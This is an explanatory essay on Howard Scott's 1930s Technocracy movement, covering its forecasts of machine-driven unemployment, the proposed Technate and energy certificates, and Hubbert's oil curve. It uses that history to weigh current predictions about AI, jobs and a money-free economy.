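# Howard Scott's Technocracy as a precedent in debates about AI, jobs and rule by experts

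## What was Howard Scott's Technocracy?

Technocracy was a social movement in the United States and Canada that drew enormous public attention in the winter of 1932–33, near the bottom of the Great Depression. Its leader, Howard Scott (1890–1970), taught that machines were eliminating paid work, that an economy run on money could not distribute what the machines produced, and that engineers should therefore govern the continent. From 1933 his followers were organised as Technocracy Inc. In lower case, "technocracy" refers more broadly to any government in which technical experts hold the power to decide. A California engineer, William H. Smyth, claimed to have coined the word in 1919. Recent writers on AI and on the politics of technology companies have cited Scott's movement as a precedent. *Technocracy 2.0*, a February 2026 essay in the Brooklyn Rail, describes a revival of its ideas in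 Silicon Valley.

### Veblen and the Technical Alliance

Scott took the idea of handing industry to engineers largely from the economist Thorstein Veblen. In *The Engineers and the Price System* (1921), Veblen argued that technicians planned the work of American industry and kept it going, while businessmen, acting for owners who took no part in production, held output down to the most profitable level. Since no plant could run without its technicians, he reasoned, a strike by enough of them would stop the whole system within weeks. A "soviet of technicians", a council of engineers advised by economists, could then allocate power, materials and transport directly.

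Veblen thought this was a remote possibility. American engineers were loyal to their employers, the public took them for cranks, and absentee ownership was secure, "just yet", a phrase he repeated several times. He thought the engineers would cause only a period of hardship unless the population consented and workers in transport and the main industries actively supported them. Before any move, the engineers would have to survey industry, publicise its waste and win those workers over.

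Scott took up the survey as chief engineer of the Technical Alliance, a small New York group of engineers, architects and other professionals that formed in 1919 or 1920 (accounts differ). Evidence in *The Technocrats 1919-1967* (Adair, 1970), a sociological thesis on the movement, suggests that Veblen had a looser tie to the group than the Brooklyn Rail implies by calling him a founding member. The group's prospectus carries his name, but a colleague of his wrote at the time that nobody had consulted most of the people listed, and that Veblen had rebuked the organisers for using his name. Guido Marx, whom Veblen had invited from California to lecture to engineers, met Scott and could not believe that he was a trained technician.

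The Alliance studied waste in industry, coal and milk distribution, and it reported on lumber for the Industrial Workers of the World, a radical union. It also began an energy survey of North America but never finished it. In May 1921 a committee of members reported that it had asked Scott for the accounts. He declined to hand them over, and the group broke up. Scott spent the next decade in Greenwich Village, promoting his ideas about the energy basis of civilisation.

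### The craze of 1932–33

Scott got a second hearing during the Depression. By the estimates Adair cites, unemployment in the United States rose from about 3–4 million in March 1930 to more than 11 million two years later. Scott revived the energy survey with two old colleagues from the Alliance and a new recruit, the geophysicist M. King Hubbert. Walter Rautenstrauch, head of industrial engineering at Columbia University, found the group a room there, and an architects' relief committee lent it 20 to 30 unemployed draftsmen. The group planned to chart production, employment and energy in American industry and agriculture over a century. By August 1932 the draftsmen had finished about 150 of the 3,000 intended charts.

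In June 1932, before the research was complete, Scott presented findings to a meeting of the American Statistical Association in New York. In August the *New York Times* reported the group's conclusion that unemployment would keep rising until the economic system collapsed. By December the Committee on Technocracy, as the Columbia group called itself, was being mentioned in newspapers, sermons and radio jokes. One Californian press sold 10,000 copies of a pamphlet on the subject in two days.

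Much of Technocracy's appeal came from its numbers. Time reported in December 1932 that American industry had a capacity of one billion horsepower, which according to the Technocrats did the work of ten billion men. Scott rated a man at about a tenth of a horsepower over an eight-hour day, so each horsepower counted as ten men. The arithmetic is correct, but it converts installed capacity into muscle power and does not measure how many jobs machines had removed, since labourers would never have done most of that work. The Technocrats also made claims about jobs, such as that a new machine for making light bulbs replaced 10,000 men.

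Reporters then began to investigate Scott's background. He had let people believe that he was a distinguished engineer, and members of the old Alliance thought he held a doctorate from a technical university in Berlin. He claimed to have been chief technician at Muscle Shoals, a wartime nitrates project in Alabama, but Time found that he had worked there in a cement-pouring gang in 1918. He later ran a small floor-polish business. American Heritage's *Howard Scott and His Technocratic Utopia*, which draws on the historian William Akin, adds that a government investigation after the war charged him with waste and shoddy workmanship. Engineers also criticized the research. Time's *Technocracy's Week* reported in January 1933 that the American Engineering Council had called Technocracy the "cleverest pseudo-scientific hoax yet perpetrated".

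On 13 January 1933, Scott addressed some 400 bankers, industrialists, economists and artists at the Hotel Pierre in New York and a national radio audience. In the text that Technocrats later reprinted, he described a century of rising energy use and warned of 20 million unemployed within eighteen months, but declined to say what anyone should do about it. "Technocracy has no theory of the assumption of power," he said. The reprint is probably tidier than what listeners heard. A journalist writing in 1934 remembered "a jumble of unfinished and half-baked sentences". Time quoted Scott boasting that his group's 14,000 published words were the most potent yet written, whereas in the reprint he wonders whether they had done their work "too well perhaps".

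The sociologist Henry Elsner's count of newspaper articles, which Adair reproduces, suggests that the speech hastened a turn against Technocracy that was already under way, though popular histories often date the movement's fall to that evening. The *New York Times* ran 10 articles in favour of Technocracy and 17 against in the three weeks up to 14 January, then 8 in favour and 21 against in the following two weeks.

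On 18 January Columbia's president denied any academic connection with Technocracy. Six days later the *Times* reported that Rautenstrauch and three other leading members had resigned, saying they disagreed with some of Scott's statements. The rest of the movement soon split too. Decades later, one participant recalled a meeting of the factions at which somebody asked whether the movement would be democratic. Scott said nothing, and Eleanor Steele, his future wife, replied that of course it would be, but "Howard should always have the power of veto."

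Those who objected gathered in the Continental Committee on Technocracy, where the writer Harold Loeb became the leading figure. Scott organized his own followers as Technocracy Inc.

### The three claims

Technocracy Inc. set out its doctrine in a 1934 textbook, the *Technocracy Study Course*, which the *2010 On Line Technocracy Study Course project* has put online. The argument has three steps.

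First, machines displace labour. The textbook argued that throughout earlier history people could produce more only by working more hours, but that in the previous two decades output had risen while hours of work fell. Scott said on the radio that an early blast furnace in Massachusetts made about three tons of iron a week, while a modern one made over 1,000 tons a day with fewer than half the men. He expected total employment to shrink, and total purchasing power with it. He thought "technological unemployment", the usual term for jobs lost to machines, was too mild for what was coming.

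Second, the price system cannot distribute abundance. By "price system" Scott meant any economy that distributes goods through money and prices. Most people in such an economy get their money by selling hours of work. If industry needs fewer hours each year, they cannot buy what it makes, and firms cut production to match. The textbook added that when thousands of small workshops supplied a product, closing one made no difference, but a dozen giant plants under the same financial pressure would expand and shut down together, so output would swing more and more violently. Scott thought public ownership would not solve the problem, because Soviet Russia still paid wages and sold goods at a price, which made it a price system too. He proposed replacing money with energy certificates, which were personal, non-transferable spending rights that expired.

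Third, Scott argued that engineers must replace politicians and businessmen. He compared society to a vehicle: an oxcart can manage on any track, but a car going sixty miles an hour needs a road with curves built for that speed, whatever the driver's opinions. Similarly, he held, a society that uses vastly more energy than its ancestors did needs controls that suit its machinery, and only technically trained people know what that machinery requires.

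This last step is much weaker than the other two. An engineer can work out how sharply a road may bend at a given speed, but the calculation does not determine where the road should go or who should pay for it. Adair makes the same complaint about technocratic thought in general, saying that it treats the question "knowledge for what" superficially or not at all. Loeb believed in machine-made abundance as firmly as Scott did but rejected his remedy, wanting instead a technical department that answered to elected authorities.

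### The Technate

Technocracy Inc. proposed a state called the Technate, which would cover all of North America and employ everyone of working age who was fit to serve. It was modeled on the Bell Telephone system. The *Study Course* noted that some 300,000 people ran the telephones and none had been elected to their posts. People who knew both the job and the candidate made each appointment, and if they chose badly, the failure soon became obvious.

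The basic unit was the "functional sequence", a whole branch of industry or service such as transport, agriculture, textiles, education or public health. The planners expected there to be between 50 and 100. Five other bodies would handle research, foreign relations, the armed forces (which included a single continental police force), the coordination of regions, and "social relations". The last of these would replace the courts and investigate disputes by scientific methods, without juries.

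Superiors would appoint people to posts within each sequence. When a sequence's top post fell vacant, the officers one rank down would nominate candidates from that sequence, and the Continental Control would choose among them. This board of about 100 people, made up of the directors of all the sequences and special bodies, would also choose one of its own members as Continental Director, the chief executive. He would serve until retirement unless two thirds of the board voted to remove him on stated charges, and vetoing his decisions would also take a two-thirds vote. Numbered squares of latitude and longitude would replace states and provinces. Scott opened the Hotel Pierre address by greeting his listeners from "Regional Division 7340", which was New York.

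Citizens had no vote in this design. The textbook openly dismissed ideas of equality and democracy as of no use. It argued that the job itself would discipline the rulers, since a director who gave a foolish order would have to carry it out in his own sequence. At Bell, an engineer could tell whether a call had gone through, and everybody agreed that it should. There is no such test for running a continent, because people disagree about what they want from the system. Only directors appointed by the same board could remove a bad Continental Director.

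### Membership and decline

Nobody knows how many people joined Technocracy Inc., because it kept the figures secret even from its members. The most commonly repeated figure is 250,000, which American Heritage gives as a possible peak for technocracy clubs in early 1933. This figure appears to come from a press release by Scott's rivals. *Technocrats Today*, a newspaper report of July 1933, attributes it to the Continental Committee, which stressed that it had no connection with Scott. Adair judges the claim "clearly inflated". The Brooklyn Rail puts membership in the late 1930s in the hundreds of thousands, also without a firm count. Adair estimates only when membership peaked, probably between 1938 and 1940, years after the newspapers had lost interest.

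That date matters to the dispute over why the movement declined. Some historians say the New Deal, President Roosevelt's programme of relief and reform, drew away its supporters. The history of the Continental Committee fits this explanation well. In 1934 it sought and got federal money for a survey of the country's productive capacity, which Loeb directed for $45 a week. Its branches merged into other reform campaigns, including one that took over the Democratic Party in Washington State, and the Committee was gone by the end of 1936. The explanation works less well for Scott's side of the movement. The press had turned against him by January 1933, two months before Roosevelt took office, and Technocracy Inc. then gained members while the New Deal was in full operation.

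Akin (1977), in *Technocracy and the American dream*, rejects the New Deal explanation. He blames the Technocrats themselves, who never reconciled their aristocracy of experts with democracy or developed a practicable theory of how to bring their system about. The movement's own papers support this. In a 1934 pamphlet, the movement told inquirers that its leaders' policy was not to discuss tactics. In a 1935 directive, it threatened to expel members who involved it in politics, while hinting that it might one day take a single, final political action of its own. Veblen had insisted on public consent and the support of organised workers. Scott replaced these with the belief that the price system would collapse by itself and the country would then turn to the people with the blueprint. Until then, members could study, recruit and wait. Scott announced dates for the collapse and then had to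 revise them.

Akin's argument explains why the movement failed to gain power better than it explains why it lost members, since people kept joining for several years even though it had no route to office. Members seem to have been willing to wait as long as the collapse of the price system looked near. The organisation adopted grey suits and fleets of grey cars, survived a wartime ban in Canada, and sent speakers across the continent in 1946 and 1947. By then every date set for the collapse had passed, and the post-war economy was growing. Technocracy Inc. split again in 1948, and membership and activity then fell steadily. Adair spent about a year among the Vancouver Technocrats in the late 1960s, when theirs was the last section still operating in Canada. Scott had trained no successor when he died on 1 January 1970.

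## Did Technocracy's forecasts fail, and what does that say about AI and jobs?

Technocracy's main forecast was wrong. Its leaders expected machines to keep reducing employment until the price system collapsed, probably before 1940, but by 1944 the United States was short of workers. They were wrong mostly because they underestimated how much output could still grow. Forecasts of mass unemployment from AI need a similar assumption about the limits of output growth.

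### The argument for permanent unemployment

Lesson 14 of the *Study Course*, in the text put online by the *2010 On Line Technocracy Study Course project*, sets out the argument most fully. It begins with coal. By the textbook's estimate, mining a ton took 12 man-hours (hours of work by one person) in about 1830. By the early 1930s the American average was 1.33, and strip mines needed about half a man-hour. Mechanised mines still produced less than a tenth of the country's coal, so the average could fall much further without any new invention.

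The Technocrats' first premise was that productivity was rising in every industry. They calculated from Federal Reserve figures that output per man-hour in manufacturing had almost exactly doubled between 1920 and June 1933, and that half of the increase had come since 1930.

Their second premise was that output would level off. They held that industries, like a colony of yeast, grow along an S-shaped curve, rapidly at first and then levelling off. Total employment in man-hours is output multiplied by the man-hours needed for each unit. As long as output grew quickly, expansion created more jobs than machines removed. Once output flattened, continued mechanisation would reduce employment. Employment in car making had peaked in 1923, six years before car production did. Farm employment had fallen from more than 12 million in 1910 to under 10.5 million in 1930. The textbook put the employment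 peak for industry as a whole in about January 1920 and concluded that employment "must continue indefinitely to decline".

Scott thought lost wages also meant lost customers. In a March 1935 speech, included in Technocracy Inc.'s *The Words and Wisdom of Howard Scott*, he described two further pressures on the price system. Population growth had slowed from 1.8 million people a year to fewer than 800,000, which removed still more customers. Debt also kept growing, and interest on it took a rising share of national income. Scott thought the price system could carry its debts only while the economy grew by more than 5 per cent a year, and he believed it would no longer grow that fast.

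The textbook was more cautious than Scott. It acknowledged that a fall in man-hours need not put anybody out of work, because a shorter working day could share out the remaining work. It concluded that the trend pointed to either rising unemployment or ever shorter working days. Scott dismissed work-sharing as one of the futile gestures that politicians would try before the end.

### The dates pass

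The Technocrats first gave 1937 as the date of the collapse, and later said "prior to 1940". Scott said in March 1935 that America would have to set out for a new social order before 1940. In Chicago the next year, he said he hoped to see another 15 million people out of work, because Technocrats did not like work, and thought the prospects good "by 1940 or 1942". Temple's *Technocracy* (1944), a hostile article in a Marxist journal, quotes an official 1938 pamphlet that moved the limit to "around 1943" and credited the date to research of "mathematical accuracy". Another pamphlet compared the movement's predictions to astronomers' predictions of eclipses.

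Scott's own figures had already shown one forecast to be wrong. In January 1933 he had warned of 20 million unemployed within eighteen months. In February 1935, seven months after that deadline, he put the number at just over 12 million.

The war then ended mass unemployment. By official estimates, the unemployment rate fell from about 25 per cent in 1933 to 1.2 per cent in 1944. Part of the fall came from the armed forces, which had more than 11 million people by then, but civilian employment also rose, from about 47.5 million in 1940 to 54 million in 1944. Factory employment, supposedly past its peak since 1920, rose from roughly 11 million in 1919 to more than 17 million in 1943.

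A Technocrat could answer that only government borrowing had made this possible, and Scott had said that public debt might save the price system for a little while. That defence became much harder to hold after 1945, when the government cut war spending and discharged millions of soldiers, and mass unemployment did not return.

Belief in technological unemployment outlasted the figures. Temple called Scott a quack, but in March 1944, when hardly anyone was out of work, he still considered it well known that machines created a chronic reserve of unemployed workers.

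### Where the arithmetic goes wrong

Employment equals output divided by output per worker. Suppose 100 workers make 100 units, and a new machine raises output per worker by 50 per cent. If people buy only 20 per cent more, the firm needs 120 ÷ 1.5 = 80 workers, and a fifth of the jobs disappear. If they buy 60 per cent more, it needs 160 ÷ 1.5, or about 107, and employment rises by roughly 7 per cent. Forecasting job losses therefore requires forecasting output as well as productivity.

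The Technocrats had reasonable evidence that productivity was rising, though they exaggerated some of it. Temple describes one of Scott's favourite examples, a machine that could lay eight miles of road a day with two workers aboard. But some 35 trucks supplied it and a large gang of labourers built the feeder lanes, so counting only the two workers aboard made the labour saving look far larger than it was.

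The Technocrats' evidence about output was much worse. They inferred a ceiling from the shape of curves that ended in the Depression. The *2010 On Line Technocracy Study Course project* shows that they placed the point where growth in car production began to slow in 1921–22, and saw a distinct levelling off after 1923, with an all-time peak of 5.6 million cars in 1929. American factories passed that figure in 1949 and built about eight million vehicles in 1950. Scott expected the population to settle at about 130 million in 1940. The census counted 132 million that year, close to his forecast, but 151 million in 1950. The textbook's curve of man-hours per unit was a composite drawn from what it called "fragmentary data", so the employment curve, which multiplied output by man-hours per unit, was the product of two rough estimates.

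The argument was right about some industries. People do not eat twice as much when food gets cheaper, and farm employment kept falling for decades. The Technocrats were wrong to extend this pattern to the whole economy. When a machine halves the labour needed to make a pair of shoes, someone receives the saving as lower prices, higher wages or profit, and can spend it on something else. In a depression people may hoard the money instead, which is one reason Scott's account seemed so convincing in 1933.

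Two prominent physicists, Karl Compton and Robert Millikan, had made the case for new industries in radio talks, pointing out that car makers employed more people than wagon makers ever had. The *Study Course* replied that the car industry had grown up while industry in general was expanding fast, and that this period was over. That was a fair objection to the claim that new industries always create more jobs than they destroy, but it assumed that nothing later would grow as cars had, and the only evidence for that was the curves.

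### Hubbert and the oil forecast

M. King Hubbert, one of the Technocrats who drew these curves, later used a similar method to make a famously successful forecast. He was a geophysicist who had joined Scott's energy survey, and he helped found Technocracy Inc. and ran its education work until about 1942. The *Technocracy Study Course* is unsigned, apart from a credit for the introduction in early editions. According to *M. King Hubbert*, a short online biography, he was its primary author, and in 1936 he wrote an article for the movement called "Man-Hours – A Declining Quantity". He therefore bears much of the responsibility for the failed employment forecast too.

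Hubbert joined Shell in 1947 and presented *Nuclear Energy and the Fossil Fuels* to the American Petroleum Institute in 1956. His method plotted annual oil production against time, so the area under the curve was the total oil extracted. That area cannot exceed the total amount of recoverable oil, so production must eventually peak and decline. Past production fixes the left side of the curve, and an estimate of total recoverable oil limits what can follow.

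Hubbert calculated that US oil production would peak in about 1965 if the country's total supply was 150 billion barrels, or in about 1970 if it was 200 billion. A third more oil delayed the peak by only five years because the country would by then be using it so fast.

The American Physical Society (APS) describes the model as a Verhulst equation, a standard formula for growth towards a limit. It can be written as

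dQ/dt = rQ(1 − Q/Q₀)

where Q is the oil extracted so far, Q₀ is the recoverable total, r is the early growth rate, and dQ/dt is the rate of production. At first Q is tiny compared with Q₀, so the bracket is close to 1 and production grows exponentially. APS's *Pedagogical Energy Modeling* fits American output from 1860 to 1920 with growth of 9 per cent a year. As the oil runs down, the bracket shrinks. Production is highest when half the oil has gone and falls to zero when none is left.

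Oil output in the 48 contiguous states peaked in 1970, at 9.4 million barrels a day, according to *Hubbert's Oil Supply Forecast*. That matched the later of Hubbert's two dates. His world forecast was much less accurate. Assuming a total of 1,250 billion barrels, he expected production to peak in about 2000 at 12.5 billion barrels a year. The world produced about twice that much in 2000, and output kept rising. American companies learned to extract oil from shale by drilling horizontally and fracturing the rock. American production passed its 1970 record in 2018 and reached about 13 million barrels a day in 2023.

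The shale boom exposed the method's weak point. In the APS version, Q₀ is the amount of oil available at a given cost, so a higher price or a better drill can raise it. Before the boom, McCabe, a geologist at the US Geological Survey, wrote in *The Rise and Fall of the Hubbert Curve* (2003) that many geologists and economists thought supply and demand determined the shape of such curves and that the abundance of the resource was only one influence.

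Even so, the oil forecast had a better foundation than the one about jobs. Oil is finite, so its production has a physical limit, even if estimates of that limit change. An economy has no fixed stock of work to use up. Hubbert could also draw on geological estimates of total oil that did not depend on the production curve, whereas the Technocrats had inferred their industrial ceiling from the curve itself. The *Study Course* had offered a single future and called it inescapable, while Hubbert published two totals with two dates, which let readers see how much his answer depended on the assumed total.

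McCabe links Hubbert's forecasting method fairly directly to Technocracy. The Technocrats used growth and decline curves to predict many social trends, and Hubbert revived the approach at Shell after the movement had faded. But McCabe also reports that the Geological Survey's statistical studies of minerals had greatly impressed Hubbert as a student in Chicago, before he moved to New York in 1930. The method probably came from geology first, and Technocracy gave him a reason to apply it to nearly everything. His success in predicting the 1970 peak in American oil production is therefore poor evidence for Scott's views on employment, which rested on a different and much more doubtful limit.

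Hubbert never gave up the older idea, however. In an interview reproduced in Resilience's *Hubbert's Prescription for Survival, A Steady State Economy*, he said that a working week of about ten hours was conceivable and complained that most employment was "merely pushing paper around". His complaint also describes where many of the jobs had gone, since offices took on more people as factories and farms needed fewer.

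### Recurring alarms and the case of AI

People expected machines to end paid work both before and after the Technocrats. *The Industrial Scrap Heap* (Ciafone, 2025), a study of technology and older workers, quotes the economic historian Aaron Benanav on this history. Drawing on Amy Sue Bix's *Inventing Ourselves Out of Jobs*, Benanav finds that visions of the automated factory appeared in the 1930s, 1950s, 1980s and 2010s, each time with predictions of catastrophic unemployment. He blames the recent weak demand for labour on industrial overcapacity and global competition, which slowed growth, rather than on automation. But he warns that the earlier errors do not prove the next prediction will be wrong, since the technical breakthroughs could still come at any time.

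The newsletter Pessimists Archive has collected many examples of past fears that technology would cause unemployment. President Eisenhower said in 1955 that such fears had always proved groundless. In 1961 *Time* ran an article called "The Automation Jobless", and in 1995 Jeremy Rifkin warned of a "workless world" in *The End of Work*.

A list of failed warnings about machines and jobs can hide the harm some workers suffered. Ciafone, citing economic historians, notes that unemployment was low in the 1920s while labour-saving equipment was pushing people out of factories, and that the new service industries were slow to hire them. Labour leaders and reformers of the time thought older workers suffered most. Someone who warned in 1928 that machines were ruining older factory workers' lives may have been right about those workers, even if the warning didn't hold for the economy as a whole.

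The usual reply to Benanav's history is that AI is a different kind of machine. One reader of Pessimists Archive argued in a comment that AI automates thinking, which leaves people where horses were when cars arrived. Earlier forecasts failed because displaced workers could move to work that machines could not do, first from farms to factories and then from factories to offices, whereas horses had no comparable work to move to. AI now writes software and does other office and research work, so it competes for the kinds of jobs that displaced workers moved into before.

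Scott foresaw some of this. In a 1964 letter, published in *History and Purpose of Technocracy* (Scott 1965), he wrote that a technological society would need decisions faster than any group of people could deliberate. He thought computers could solve nearly all of a corporation's problems except finding someone able to ask them an intelligent question about "direction and design". He therefore still saw a role for technical experts, but AI puts that role in doubt as well.

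As machines take over more of a job, output must also rise more steeply to keep the same number of people employed. If AI does 80 of every 100 hours of work in an occupation, output must rise fivefold. If it does 95, output must rise twentyfold. If it does all 100, no increase in output will bring the jobs back. Scott wrote that the labour needed for each unit was approaching "the limit of zero". Temple mocked this as science fiction, but it is now a reasonable worry for some kinds of mental work.

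Lasting unemployment across the economy also requires that people cannot find enough other paid work, whether because machines do the new tasks too or because too few customers want what people can still offer. The Technocrats skipped this step in the argument by assuming that output had stopped growing. Anyone who infers how many jobs will be left from what AI can do skips it in much the same way.

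It is too early to tell from employment figures whether AI will displace large numbers of workers. Ciafone wrote at the end of 2025 that it seemed poised to do so, but that nobody could know its full effect. AI systems that can carry out long professional tasks alone are very new in late 2026, and firms take time to reorganise around a new technology. A low unemployment rate is therefore weak evidence that jobs are safe, particularly since so much displacement in the 1920s did not show up in the rate. Job losses in a single occupation are also weak evidence of a wider loss of jobs, because farming lost workers for decades while total employment grew.

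The evidence for the AI forecast would be much stronger if total hours of paid work fell for years while output kept growing, and displaced workers failed to find jobs in other fields. This decline would have to occur outside a recession. The Technocrats insisted that their curves excluded the Depression, but half of the productivity gain they relied on had come since 1930, when firms were closing plants and laying off workers for lack of customers.

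## Did Technocracy anticipate basic income and an economy without money?

Technocracy anticipated part of the idea of a basic income. It promised everyone over 25 an equal income for life, whether or not they could work. But it also proposed abolishing money and prices, which a basic income leaves in place. Its substitute for money, the energy certificate, could have recorded what people consumed and helped factories plan. But the certificate offered no way to decide who should have things that nobody can make more of, and recent predictions that AI will make money irrelevant have the same weakness.

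### How the certificates would work

The Technocrats objected to money because people could save it, trade it and steal it, and because its purchasing power changed. In the *Technocracy Study Course* they imagined a government that plans $200 billion worth of goods for the year and hands out $200 billion to buy them. Prices might change during the year, so that the money no longer bought the goods. Some people would save part of their share, leaving goods unsold and factories idle. Others would get hold of their neighbours' money and in time buy control of the system.

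Energy seemed a better unit. Engineers can measure the energy used in every industrial process, and dividing a factory's total by its output gives the energy used to make each item. Driving a Ford 15 miles, for example, took about a gallon of petrol.

The Continental Control, the Technate's governing board, would decide how much energy the continent could use over the next two years. It would subtract the energy needed for new roads, houses, schools and hospitals, for local transport and communications, and for the care and education of children. Each adult would get an equal share of the rest, to use on goods and services. The textbook's example is 100,000 kilogram-calories per person per day, a little more than the energy in three gallons of petrol.

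Each person would then receive a booklet of certificates, which would work rather like blank cheques. *The Energy Certificate* (Fezer, 1938), a pamphlet for the movement, gives an example. An engine operator in a steel plant has 13,090 units left and buys a pair of shoes for 23. He signs a certificate and hands it over, and a machine prints his new balance, 13,067, on the next one in the booklet. The shop cannot spend the 23 units, because the purchase has cancelled them.

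Any units left at the end of the period would expire. If the total allotment matched the energy in four billion tons of coal and people used only three billion, the other billion would stay in the ground. The Technocrats chose a two-year period because a full cycle of production on the continent, including the growth of Cuban sugar cane, took more than a year (14 to 15 months, according to Fezer).

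The shoe buyer's certificate also recorded his sex, age group, birthplace, residence and exact job, down to his number among the 22 men in his unit. The machine added the shoes' size and style and the time of sale, 9:05 p.m. on the 205th day of the year. The Technocrats compared the combined records to the instrument panel of a power plant. Fezer said the system could also trace a person's movements across the continent if necessary. Since one organisation would run both the shops and the police, citizens would have had little protection against that use.

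### Who would be paid, and for how much work

Printings of the *Technocracy Study Course* differ on who would receive the full share. A later printing gives it to "all adults above the age of 25", while the earlier text reproduced by the *2010 On Line Technocracy Study Course project* has only "all would receive a large income". Both versions treat the care of children as a general overhead, but both also describe a certificate colour for people who have not started work, so some younger people must have had their own certificates. Fezer gives the clearest answer, with an equal share from age 25 and a "maintenance allowance" from birth until then, but he did not say how large the allowance would be.

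Adults would work from 25 to 45, for four hours a day on four days out of seven. Before holidays, that comes to

16 hours × 52 weeks × 20 years = 16,640 hours.

Someone who works 40 hours a week for 40 years works 83,200 hours. Before holidays, the Technate would have required a fifth of that. The plan also allowed 78 consecutive days off each year, which left 165 working days, or 660 hours a year and 13,200 hours over 20 years. A conventional worker with two weeks off a year would work about six times as many hours over 40 years. The Technocrats did expect a transitional period of six- or eight-hour days while they rebuilt the continent's industry.

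The Technocrats thought they could manage with so little labour by mechanising further and making goods last longer. They calculated that if razor blades lasted three years instead of three days, the country could scrap about 99 per cent of its razor factories. Technocracy Inc.'s *Technocracy in Plain Terms* (1939) adds that salesmen, bankers, insurance agents and bookkeepers would no longer be needed in those jobs. Seven groups of workers would take their days off in rotation, and six shifts would cover each day, so that plant was hardly ever idle. Running a factory around the clock reduces the machinery and buildings needed, but it does much less to reduce the labour in each product.

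The promised standard of living is harder to believe than the hours. The cover of The Technocrats Magazine (1933) offered every family "energy dollars" worth $20,000 a year. By 1939 Technocracy Inc. was promising the equivalent of $20,000 a year, at 1929 prices, to every man, woman and child. For the roughly 122 million Americans of 1929, that would total more than $2.4 trillion, over twenty times what the country produced that year. The organisation said that statistics supported the figure but did not include the proof in the pamphlet.

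### Was it a universal basic income?

People have often described the scheme in more familiar terms than the Technocrats used. In an oral history held by Columbia University, Frances Perkins, Roosevelt's Secretary of Labor, recalled it as a four-hour day at a living wage, with wages and prices in balance. That describes ordinary work-sharing, but the certificates would have abolished both wages and prices. In the Brooklyn Rail essay, Anton Cebalo calls the scheme "a universal basic income based on production quotas".

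Cebalo is partly right. A universal basic income (UBI) is a regular cash payment to everyone, with no test of means or work. The certificates would also have come regularly and gone to individuals rather than households, and women would have received the same as men. Technocracy Inc. told its readers that goods were not a reward for work and that anyone unable to work would get the same amount as everyone else.

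It is less clear how Technocracy would have treated people who could work but refused to. In the text from the *2010 On Line Technocracy Study Course project*, the Technocrats wrote that they had "deliberately left out" of their design those who could perform a useful service but did not. The same lesson promises an uninterrupted income until death, but it does not explain whether a healthy thirty-year-old who stayed at home would receive it, as he would under a UBI.

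The term "production quotas" is also misleading, because the energy allotment limited how much people could consume, and factories were to make only as much as people took.

The biggest difference is that a UBI is money. Its recipients can save it, give it to a relative or put it towards a business, and they can earn more on top. The certificate would have been a person's whole income, and everyone would have received the same amount. It could have been spent only on items for personal use. Fezer explained that people would not own cars, but would be charged for transport by time and distance.

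Proposals closer to UBI were already well known in the 1930s, and the Technocrats rejected them. The British engineer C. H. Douglas, who founded the social credit movement, wanted to pay every citizen a national dividend. The Townsend plan would have given Americans over 60 a pension of $200 a month, provided they retired and spent it within the month. Technocracy Inc. dismissed both as the work of "Symptom Doctors" who kept the price system alive. Fezer also ruled out "social dividends", arguing that they presupposed scarcity.

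### The pricing problem

The Technate would charge buyers the energy used to make each item, and this charge could change only if the production process changed. Suppose a factory makes 1,000 blue coats and 1,000 brown ones, using 50 units of energy for each. If 1,500 people want blue and 500 want brown, an ordinary shop can raise the price of the blue coats and cut the price of the brown ones until enough customers switch. The Technate would charge 50 units for either. Five hundred people would not get the blue coat they wanted, and unless they settled for brown, 500 brown coats would be left over.

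The Technocrats replied that consumption records would guide production. Technocracy Inc. described every purchase as a vote, and promised that citizens would give up voting every few years in exchange for voting many times a day. For example, after seeing which coats sold, a factory could make 1,500 blue ones and 500 brown ones without changing its total energy use.

This is a good answer for coats. Sales figures alone would show that 1,000 people had bought blue coats, but not that another 500 had wanted one. But the certificates recorded the time of each purchase, so planners could see that the blue coats had sold out quickly, and shops could keep waiting lists. Many ordinary firms restock popular goods without changing the price.

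Charging for goods by the energy they take to produce fails when supply is fixed. If 100 holiday cabins on a lake shore took the same energy to build and maintain as 100 on a dull plain, they would carry the same charge. If a thousand families wanted the lake in July, planners could see that demand in their records, but they could not make more shoreline. Staggered holidays would help, though many families would still prefer July to January. Officials would have to hold a lottery, run a queue, pick the families themselves or charge more units for the lake. That higher charge would be a price rather than a measure of energy.

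Many other things are scarce in this way, such as the best seats in a theatre, original paintings and particular people's time. Fezer left human effort out of the energy accounts because it made up less than 2 per cent of the energy consumed. An hour with the continent's best piano teacher would therefore have cost about the same as an hour with its worst.

Fezer's general answer was abundance. He argued that air has no price because there is enough for everybody, and that any other necessary thing could become like air. He conceded that the certificate was "not applicable to any society operating under scarcity conditions". This is a large concession, because some things would stay scarce however much output grew. Abundant energy and better machines might make coats almost as plentiful as air, but not places on a lake shore in July. The Technate would therefore always have needed another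 rule, alongside the energy charge, for allocating scarce things.

Rationing by price is fairer when everyone has the same income, because the usual objection, that the rich outbid the poor, loses most of its force. That objection was serious in the 1930s, but the Technocrats planned to make incomes equal. Under their plan, a family that paid extra for the lake would have had less to spend on other things, and a family that cared less about lakes could have kept its units. The Technocrats still ruled prices out because they blamed them for the Depression.

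### Musk and Khosla on the end of money

Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, has made predictions that sound much like Technocracy. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Elon Musk’s vision of a post-money future got mocked*, reports Musk telling *The Economist* that by 2036 AI and robots would produce so much that money would become irrelevant. Months earlier, he had said on a podcast that money "disappears as a concept" once machines can meet all human needs without wages to allocate labour. He has also called energy "the true currency" and predicted a "universal high income" rather than a basic one.

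Musk and the Technocrats both closely tie money to paying for work, and both promise plenty rather than a minimum, but they give energy different roles. The Technocrats wanted to count energy so that they could ration it equally. Musk's remark is about what stays valuable when machines do the work, since the machines still need power. It does not imply that everyone should get the same amount of energy, or that a board of engineers should set the budget.

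Musk argues that people want money only for goods and services, so it loses its purpose when there are more of these than anyone can consume. Fezer made nearly the same argument with his example of air. Both overlook things that stay scarce however much robots produce, such as lake shore for cabins. Musk also expects deflation, a fall in prices, to become the main economic problem of the period. A "universal high income" would presumably be paid in money too, so these predictions make sense only as stages on the way to an economy without it. He has not explained how scarce things would be rationed once money was gone.

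When Musk describes this future, he cites the Culture novels of the Scottish science-fiction writer Iain M. Banks, which portray a civilisation without money where superintelligent machines run the economy. There is no evidence that he drew on Technocracy. His grandfather was a member, but that does not establish where Musk got the idea, and Cebalo allows in the Brooklyn Rail that today's technology leaders may not even know of the old movement. Science fiction seems a likelier source, if only because Musk cites it.

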